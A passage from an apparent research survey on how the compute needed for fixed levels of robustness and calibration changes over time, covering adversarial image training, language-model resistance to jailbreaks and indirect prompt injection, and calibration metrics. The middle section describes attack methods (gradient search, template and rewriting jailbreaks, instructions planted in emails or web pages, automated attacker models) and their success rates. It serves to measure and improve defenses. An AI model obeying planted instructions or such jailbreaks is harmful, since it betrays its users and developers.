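Shafahi and colleagues made the first large saving. Their "free" adversarial training computes gradients for the parameters and the pixels in the same backward pass, so each pass improves both the model and the attack. To give the attack several steps, it trains on the same batch up to ten times in a row and cuts the number of passes through the dataset by the same factor. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for 7-step PGD training on the same kind of network. Both defenses had a robust accuracy of about 46%.

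Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, then returned to single-step FGSM. Researchers had written it off as a training method, because the resulting models collapsed under stronger attacks. Wong and colleagues found that it worked if the attack started from a random point within the limit instead of from the original image. They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a Stanford competition for training ordinary classifiers quickly. One was a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of passes through the data, and the other was half-precision arithmetic. They measured the time to reach about 45% robust accuracy on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card:

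| Method | Minutes |
|---|---|
| 7-step PGD, as in 2017 | 4,966 |
| "Free" training, as in 2019 | 674 |
| 7-step PGD with DAWNBench techniques | 17.5 |
| "Free" training with DAWNBench techniques | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start with DAWNBench techniques | 6.3 |

From mid-2017 to January 2020 the cost fell 783-fold, or about 13-fold a year.

The training time needed to reach a given clean accuracy was falling at a similar pace. Stanford DAWN's *cifar10 training*, the competition's table of results, lists two models that reached 94% accuracy on one V100 card, one in 68 minutes in January 2018 and the other in 58 seconds in October 2019. Training time therefore fell 70-fold, or about 11.4-fold a year. The carry-over ratio is ln 13.2 / ln 11.4, or about 1.1, so the efficiency gain carried over in full.

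This figure depends on the starting point. By April 2018 the table already had an entry of under six minutes on a V100. From that entry onward, the compute needed for clean accuracy fell only 3.3-fold a year, which would make the ratio 2.2. Clean accuracy and robustness can also be compared from the same starting point, the network that Madry and colleagues used. Going by the timings of Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training of that network would have taken about 715 minutes on an RTX 2080 Ti. In Lambda's *ResNet9*, a blog post by a cloud-computing company, a much faster design reached 94% in 131 seconds on the same type of card. That is a 327-fold fall, compared with 783-fold for robustness, and the ratio of the logarithms is 1.15.

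Most of the reduction in robust training time came from research on accuracy. Wong and colleagues cut PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 17.5 by switching to a smaller network and the DAWNBench techniques, keeping the 7-step attack unchanged. A faster attack then cut the time by only a further factor of 2.8. These figures measure training time rather than the number of operations, and half precision speeds up operations without reducing their number. But the fast ordinary classifiers also used half precision, so this should affect the ratio of the robust and ordinary rates less than either rate alone.

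The first of two more serious objections is that the cheapest method, random-start FGSM, is weaker than it looks. Wong and colleagues tested it with a 50-step PGD attack and found that some small changes to the method, such as a larger step size, made robust accuracy drop suddenly to 0% while clean accuracy stayed high. They called this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a different network trained with random-start FGSM had only 35.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 0% when the limit on pixel changes rose from 8/255 to 10/255. The paper's improved single-step method scored 51.3% against a 50-step PGD attack but 42.4% against AutoAttack, so a method that scores 45% against PGD can score well below that against AutoAttack. Counting only the saving with the 7-step attack avoids relying on the weaker method and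 gives a 284-fold fall in cost, about 9-fold a year, and a carry-over ratio of 0.9.

The other objection, that the robust models gave up clean accuracy, is harder to answer. The 2017 model had 87.3% clean accuracy, and a run of the fast method that reached 46% robust accuracy had 83.8%. Neither is close to 94%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture, finds that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy substantially. Strictly, only models with at least 94% clean and 45% robust accuracy should count. The best model from Bartoldson and colleagues almost qualifies, with 93.68% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is far above 45% and it used over 10^21 FLOP. Nobody has measured how quickly the compute needed to reach both targets is falling, so the ratio near 1 applies only to robustness on its own.

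### How the answer changes with the level

At higher levels of robustness the evidence is much thinner, and the rate for clean accuracy has itself changed a great deal since 2019.

| Level on CIFAR-10 | Period | Fall in cost | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% clean | January 2018 to October 2019 | 70× | 11× |
| 94% clean | 2019 to mid-2026 | 5.7× | 1.3× |
| About 45% robust (PGD attack) | mid-2017 to January 2020 | 783× | 13× |
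| About 45% robust, 7-step training only | mid-2017 to January 2020 | 284× | 9× |
| About 71% robust (AutoAttack) | 2023 to 2024 | 1.25× to 2× | 1.25× to 2× |
| 74% robust (AutoAttack) | first reached in 2024 | no earlier cost | unknown |

Progress on reaching 94% clean accuracy faster slowed sharply once the easy speedups had been found. Jordan reports that the best 2019 method takes 10.4 seconds on an A100 card, a 2023 method 6.3 seconds and his own 3.29 seconds. According to Fulcrum's post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the AI model Claude Fable 5 has since cut the record to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images before full-size ones. The 11-fold yearly fall of 2018 and 2019 was therefore a burst of optimization rather than a long-run rate, and so was the 13-fold fall for robustness.

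The compute needed for clean accuracy also depends on the target. Jordan's methods for 95% and 96% took about 4 and 20 times as much compute as the one for 94%. Between 94% and 96%, clean error falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.14, close to the 0.12 for reducible loss in robust training. High robustness takes so much compute partly because the best models still fail on a quarter of the attacked images, whereas clean error is already down to a few percent.

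At about 71% robust accuracy, the only available comparison is between the 2023 record holder and the more efficient models of 2024. The reported 20% saving in training compute is a factor of 1.25. Over roughly the same period, the time needed for 94% clean accuracy fell by a factor of 1.9, which gives a carry-over ratio of about 0.35. But 20% is probably an underestimate, because Bartoldson and colleagues were not looking for the smallest run that would match the record. The model they trained with as much compute as the record holder beat it by 0.9 percentage points, and on their scaling law a gain of that size takes roughly twice the compute. If the saving is a factor of 2, the ratio is about 1.1. One pair of models is not enough to determine which ratio is closer.

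Intermediate levels are no easier to judge. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces part of an older table from RobustBench, the main leaderboard for this field. The table lists a WideResNet-28-10 network from 2019 with 59.5% robust accuracy and a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, from 2021 with 58.5%. The newer model takes less compute to run, but its training used an extra 100 million synthetic images, so it may not have taken less compute to train.

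We can't calculate a yearly rate for 74%, because earlier methods had never reached that level at any budget, which leaves no older compute figure to compare with the 10^21 FLOP of 2024. A first success at a new level shows that methods, data or budgets improved, but we can measure the saving only when someone reaches the same level again with less compute.

Newer results do not fill these gaps. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that robustness benchmarks have ranked models without counting the compute behind them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a mid-sized network, WideResNet-34-10, still reaches only about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a defense published in 2025. That is about six points more than Madry and colleagues achieved in 2017. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* lists a large model, MeanSparse Swin-L, with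 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy. Scores like these can come from better methods or larger budgets, and we cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing the training compute.

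## Resistance of language models to jailbreaks and hijacking

Attacks on language models have no equivalent of the fixed limit on pixel changes that makes CIFAR-10 scores comparable. An attacker can write anything, watch how the model responds and try again.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses a prompt to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read, to divert the agent from its user's task. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants.

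### Why a level of resistance must include the attacker's effort

An attack success rate means little unless we know how hard the attacker tried. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested 19 models with attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks when the attacker had one attempt per task, and most approached 100% after ten attempts.

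The attacker's ability matters as much as the number of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 100 hijacking scenarios, using Gemini models from Google DeepMind as automated attackers. A model counted as resisting a scenario if no attempt got it to take a particular action unrelated to the user's task.

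| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Same model attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | – | 5% | 1% |
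| GLM-5.3 | 8% | – | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | – | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% or 10% of the scenarios, depending on the attacker and its budget. The planted actions were mostly harmless, so the test measures whether a model keeps following its user's instructions, not whether it recognizes danger. Google DeepMind switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so the scores are for the models alone.

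Success rates also depend on details unrelated to the attacker's skill. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the same attack could succeed much more or less often depending on what was already in the model's context. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a study of twelve models, wrapping a harmful request in other text multiplied the odds of success by 5.7 to 18.1. A model that complies with 3% of plain harmful requests would then comply with about 15% to 36% of wrapped ones.

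A definition of a fixed level of resistance must therefore specify an attacker and a budget, for example "resists 150 attempts by Gemini 3.6 Flash in 75% of scenarios". Researchers state the budget in attempts, compute or hours of expert work, and there is no conversion rate between these units.

### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models are harder to attack without being trained to resist attacks. They used ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They also tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

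Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive or checking whether two passwords match. Even tiny models do well on some of these; the smallest Pythia model identified spam with 98% accuracy and the largest with 99%. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it, so mistakes the model already made did not count as a lack of robustness.

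Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as uneven, with smaller differences between sizes.

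The exception was refusing harmful requests, where larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. These were the only models in the study that had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models benefit more from it.

### What adversarial training costs at each size

Each round of adversarial training exposed the classifiers to new attacks against their latest version. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Unlike in image classification, accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved. On the spam task, adversarial training that used only 0.001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute reduced the success rate of a fixed-strength attack from 50% to under 10%.

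Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example takes more to process. This favors carry-over, because if better methods let a developer reach the same accuracy with a smaller model, this kind of adversarial training should take less compute too.

Small models may gain narrower protection, though. When the attack text moved slightly within the input, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it moved to the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

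Howe and colleagues also compared how much attackers and defenders get from extra compute. For each model they plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, A, against the compute spent on adversarial training, D, with both on logarithmic scales. The points lie roughly on a line of slope s, which means

A ∝ D^s

A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 at every size. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, the defender uses compute only once, while the attacker has to use it again for every input.

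The lines for larger models lie higher, so attacking a larger model takes more compute than attacking a smaller one with the same amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing. Efficiency gains can work against defenders because they let developers reach the same accuracy with smaller models, where the attacker's advantage is greatest.

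These results come mostly from classifiers and from one type of defense. Cheaper ways to generate training attacks might improve the slopes.

### Size against expensive and cheap attacks

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much compute attackers need to make chat models comply with harmful requests. They ran three published jailbreak methods on ten models, using 200 requests from a standard benchmark and up to ten steps per attack. For each model and method, they plotted risk, the share of requests for which the attack had succeeded, against the average compute used so far. The compute at which risk reaches 50% gives a single number for comparing models.

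| Qwen2.5 model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Increase from smallest to largest | 20× | 2.5× | 2.8× |

*Compute to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations per request.*

Larger models were more resistant to gradient search, the most compute-intensive attack, but size barely helped against attacks that need little compute. After ten steps, gradient search had succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% of requests to the largest. Templates succeeded on 99% and 94%, respectively.

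Even the 20-fold increase mostly reflects the larger model's size. Each step of a gradient search runs the model under attack many times, so a step takes about 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times larger. The number of steps therefore rose by only about a third. Howe and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps to break.

The attack also takes little compute in absolute terms. 400 trillion operations is less than a billionth of the 7-billion-parameter model's training compute, based on Howe and colleagues' estimate of how much text it trained on. An attacker can sometimes avoid that computation by preparing the attack on a smaller model. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, although more compute did not raise that share much.

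Other recent comparisons don't show a steady benefit from size either. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found that plain harmful requests succeed much less often on larger models. But in *JailBound* (2026), Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 12B were each more vulnerable than both smaller and larger models in the same series. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (correlation −0.64), but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time on Llama-3.1 8B and 62.0% on Mistral 7B, although the two models are nearly equal in size.

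### From ten minutes to seven hours

Developers' newest models differ from their older ones in much more than size, so comparisons across generations are a separate test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an early one, from a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and about 62,000 succeeded. Planted instructions worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. Newer models were not clearly more robust than older ones, and o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in robustness despite similar capability.

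The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more encouraging result. The institute's experts time how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. They tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break and the later one more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

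Part of the 40-fold difference reflects what the attackers already knew, because a publicly known attack worked on the earlier system while the later one required a new attack. The times are also for whole systems, and some developers had added separate models that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. A longer time therefore does not necessarily mean that the underlying model had become more resistant.

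The institute attributes the improvement to the effort and money that companies put into defenses rather than to greater capability. It cites an R² of 0.097 between capability and robustness, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models. But that figure comes from the spring 2025 competition, not from the jailbreak times the institute uses it to explain.

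A better test compares topics within a single model, which holds capability constant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Its developer had put far more work into defending against biological misuse, which supports the institute's explanation. However, the institute notes that topics with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a developer can block them without refusing many harmless questions. Some of the 30-fold difference may therefore come from the topic itself.

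### The late-2025 hijacking competition

Results from the next large competition, held in late 2025, make it possible to compare different models from the same developer. Dziemian and colleagues analyzed 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to hijack 13 models without leaving a sign of the attack in the model's final answer. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

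Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the larger models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus, 1.0% on the mid-sized Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku, the smallest. The comparison is imperfect because Haiku had thinking enabled and the other two did not. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier, a model from the previous generation.

The differences between developers were larger. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku and 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across all 13 models, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31. The relationship was equally weak in the spring 2025 competition, where the R² was 0.097 (a correlation of 0.31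 in size). Capability may help a little, but with 13 models a correlation this weak could be chance (p = 0.3).

Competition results go out of date quickly. CAISI, the US government center that helped analyze the data, writes in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that the organizers have run further rounds, including in April, June, July and August 2026. Kurakin and colleagues report that by the fall, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

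Their own tests suggest that resistance has improved, but the size of the improvement depends on the attacker. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, resistance rose from 17% for the oldest Gemini model to 100% for the newest. When each model faced an attacker as capable as itself, resistance rose from 17% to 87%, but almost all of the gain came between Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse than its predecessor on this measure. The attackers started from strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, which may have made the newer models look more resistant than they are.

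The three open-weight models in the same tests performed well on standard capability benchmarks but resisted attacks in no more than 9% of scenarios, even against the weakest attacker. If resistance improved with capability, they should have scored much closer to the newer Gemini models.

### What separate safety training adds

The clearest evidence that resistance to jailbreaks takes separate effort comes from models that differ only in their later training. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved after successive training stages. Template attacks needed 9.2 trillion operations to reach 50% risk on the base version and 52.4 trillion, almost six times as many, on the version trained on example conversations. In Qwen2.5, a 15-fold increase in model size raised the compute needed for the same attack only 2.8-fold.

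Later training stages undid part of the gain. Training on people's preferences between answers lowered the figure to 40.9 trillion, and a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers lowered it to 25.7 trillion. Over these two stages, the success rate after ten steps rose from 50% to 90%. A developer can therefore make a model more useful but less robust without changing its size.

Safety training can also protect a model against one attack and leave it more exposed to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. After ten steps, attacks written by another model succeeded on 75% of requests to the SafeRL version, compared with 98% for the original. But gradient search succeeded on 67% of requests to the SafeRL version, compared with 36% for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language,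 so it did not prepare the model for the strange strings that gradient search produces.

Broader protection can take far more compute. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest safety training run that any developer has published. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. The run used about as much compute as a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning stage, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

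When GPT-Red attacked OpenAI's models in scenarios from the late-2025 hijacking competition, its success rate fell with each new model from GPT-5.3 onward and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. None of the human participants' attacks from that competition worked on GPT-5.6. The model's resistance was lower, from just over 50% to 89%, against strong attacks and in settings that OpenAI had kept out of training.

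GPT-5.6 is also more capable than its predecessors, so these results alone can't show that the safety training was responsible. Smaller controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. Wallace and colleagues trained copies of the same model against different attackers. Resistance improved fastest, and ended highest, when the attacker was also being trained.

The same attacker can help train many models, so OpenAI does not have to build one from scratch for each model. Other developers may not benefit, since Kurakin and colleagues point out that most groups that build such attackers keep them private to prevent misuse. A company that trains a small model cheaply would have to build its own attacker or use weaker ones.

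### Thinking longer before answering

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers to try to make it more robust. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned while under attack. Neither model had special training against the attacks in the study.

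Longer thinking usually helped models resist attacks on tasks with a clear right answer, including arithmetic problems with a misleading message inserted and web searches in which a page contained planted instructions. In many of these tasks, the attack success rate approached zero as thinking time increased, although in some it rose at first. With requests for harmful help, however, attackers kept finding wordings that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more thinking did not remove the ambiguity.

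That distinction fits the earlier results for QwQ-32B, which became much better at ignoring planted instructions when it thought longer but only slightly better at refusing harmful requests. It doesn't explain every result. In the spring 2025 competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust and barely helped o3-mini. In follow-up tests after the late-2025 competition, previously successful attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it.

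The gains may have been smaller because competitors could adapt to the models they faced and because their tasks were messier than arithmetic. Zaremba and colleagues also list conditions that thinking time can't supply. A model must be able to distinguish instructions from data, and the rules that apply must come from its training or its instructions. More thinking helps it apply those rules to unfamiliar cases.

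Thinking time is therefore an unreliable substitute for safety training, and it can be expensive. QwQ-32B's gains against planted instructions came with a 160-fold increase in its thinking limit. A developer pays for training once but pays for thinking every time the model answers, so running a model safely could be expensive even if training it was cheap.

### Why there is no carry-over ratio

Resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking depends mainly on work separate from increasing a model's capability or size. Models with similar scores on ordinary tests differ in how hard they are to attack, and Tulu 3 versions of the same size performed differently. Size still has some effect, since compute-heavy attacks need even more compute against larger models, and larger models can learn from fewer attacked examples.

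No published study appears to have tracked how the training compute needed for a fixed level of resistance changes from year to year. Kurakin and colleagues tested four Gemini models against the same attacker with the same budget, so their results come close to providing the resistance measurements for such a trend. The trend would also require each model's training compute, including any spent on safety, which Google DeepMind has not published. Even with those figures, it would apply only to models that received the necessary safety training.

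The carry-over ratio depends on how much of the total compute goes to safety. In the earlier example, safety training took a fixed amount of compute equal to 1% of the original training run, and the ratio was 0.94. At 10%, the total would fall 7.6-fold over three years while the compute for accuracy alone fell 22.6-fold, and the ratio would be 0.65. Howe and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small share can be enough against a known attack, but GPT-Red suggests that attackers that adapt may require a much larger one.

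Measuring resistance against a fixed attacker also leaves out improvements in attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself and in 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, with the same number of attempts. To keep resistance at 73% against Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash's developer would have had to devote more resources to defense, even if nothing else about the model changed.

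## Calibration

Calibration involves no attacker, so a given level of calibration means the same thing from one year to the next. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. People who rely on a model need calibrated confidence to decide which answers to check. Choosing a measure is difficult because some measures improve whenever accuracy does, and others give a useless model a perfect score.

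### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

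| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 points, or 0.09. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. Here it is 11 points.

The result also depends on where the confidence comes from. Token confidence is the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer. It is often the only kind available to someone who can see just the model's text.

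Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured a model's confidence in a whole answer by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the share in the largest group. A model that gives some version of "Paris" 40 times out of 50 is 80% confident. This takes about 50 times as much compute as answering once.

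These kinds of confidence can differ widely. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer et al., 2026) compares ten ways of estimating the confidence of 11 models. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the average ECE was 0.61 for stated confidence, 0.39 for token confidence, and 0.08 for a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer will be right. A developer can therefore change the calibration error more than sevenfold by switching methods, without changing the model's answers.

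### Why the Brier score improves with accuracy

The Brier score is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence in an answer and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. To see what goes into the score, take all the answers a model gives with the same confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. For each answer,

c − o = (c − a) + (a − o)

Squaring this gives (c − a)² + 2(c − a)(a − o) + (a − o)². The middle term averages to zero, because o averages to a. The last term averages to a(1 − a), because a share a of the answers contribute (1 − a)² each and the rest contribute a² each. Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

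Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first part measures calibration and equals the square of the RMS calibration error. The second part, called refinement, is small when a model's confidence separates answers that are nearly all right from answers that are nearly all wrong. In the example above, the two parts are 0.012 and 0.1925, which add up to a Brier score of 0.2045.

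Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 70% confident, while another is right 90% of the time and always 100% confident. Both are overconfident by 10 points, but the first has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25 and the second 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The Brier score improves by more than half with no improvement in calibration, which is why it tracked accuracy so closely in the Safetywashing study while RMS calibration error did not.

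On very hard tests, the effect can reverse. A model that is right 10% of the time and always 10% confident scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.25 of a model that is right half the time and always 50% confident.

### A perfectly calibrated, useless model

A model that is right 72% of the time and always states 72% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The model in the example has the same accuracy and is right more often when it is more confident, yet its Brier score is slightly worse than this model's 0.2016.

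The problem shows up in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model in the example has an AUROC of 0.62, while the model that always states its average has 0.5. Xia and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, where always stating the average accuracy of 50% gave an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

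AUROC can also mislead. In the same simulation, a method that based its confidence on how hard each question was, and not on the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 0.01. Such a method can help choose which questions to send to a person, but it cannot help choose between two different answers to the same question.

For the carry-over ratio, a fixed level of calibration must therefore include thresholds on at least two measures, such as an ECE below 0.05 and an AUROC above 0.80 on a named test. Most published results cover only one of these measures.

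### Two kinds of calibration that scale barely changes

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies calibration over long passages of text. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy, which is how uncertain it is about each next token as it writes, equals its log loss, which is how badly it predicts text written by people. In practice, entropy rises as the passage gets longer, because each odd token the model produces makes further odd tokens more likely.

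Cao and colleagues measured the gap in 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the gap scaled as a power of model size, with an exponent ranging from about 0 for older model families to −0.13 for newer ones. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10^10 times as much data and a model larger by the same factor, so by the 6ND rule compute grows by a factor of 10^20. Halving the gap would take about a million times the compute, compared with about 90 times for halving the reducible loss.

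Computer code differed, with an exponent of around −0.3, so halving the error takes about 100 times the compute, close to the figure for loss.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model in which a text goes wrong once it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the token ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely lowers the chance, because larger datasets keep adding new rare words. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3.

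Developers already reduce entropy by making models favor likely tokens and by training them to follow instructions, but both methods make the text less varied and increase log loss. Cao and colleagues proved that calibration without these effects is possible in principle, though their procedure is impractical. They also suspect that newer model families have better scaling exponents because of changes in training data. If so, better methods may improve calibration where scale does not. But entropy calibration is only indirect evidence of how well calibrated a model is when it answers questions, since it can assign a high probability to its next token even when the answer is false.

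Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of models' confidence in whole answers, in more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered without reasoning first were well calibrated at almost every size, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining removes calibration errors that are easy to correct. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence in its whole answer is 70%, it could lower its training loss by shifting some probability away from that answer. It can make this correction only if it can predict its answer before it starts writing. It usually cannot do so when it reasons step by step on math problems, and calibration broke down there.

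Calibration also got worse when developers trained models for something other than predicting text. A version of Mistral 7B trained on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, made its calibration much worse.

The lack of correlation favors carry-over because it means small base models are already calibrated. If a developer reaches the same accuracy with a smaller base model, its ECE should be no worse, so the carry-over ratio would be 1 on that measure alone. But most people use models that have had further training, and for those the training method matters more than size.

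### Stated confidence in small models

Other evidence suggests that calibration does improve with scale. Nakkiran and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which larger models had better-calibrated token confidence on multiple-choice questions. Xia and colleagues, who averaged over many ways of estimating confidence, found a weaker improvement with size.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows what such an improvement can consist of. The study asked 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a test of grade-school science, and from TruthfulQA. The results for the Qwen2.5 family were:

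| Parameters | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

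The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.497 to 0.023 on ARC and from 0.631 to 0.129 on TruthfulQA. It fell because accuracy rose closer to the models' stated confidence, which hardly changed. The larger models were not more cautious, and the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and test.

AUROC improved much less, and the largest models were still far from reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had a low ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost as uninformative as giving its average accuracy for every question.

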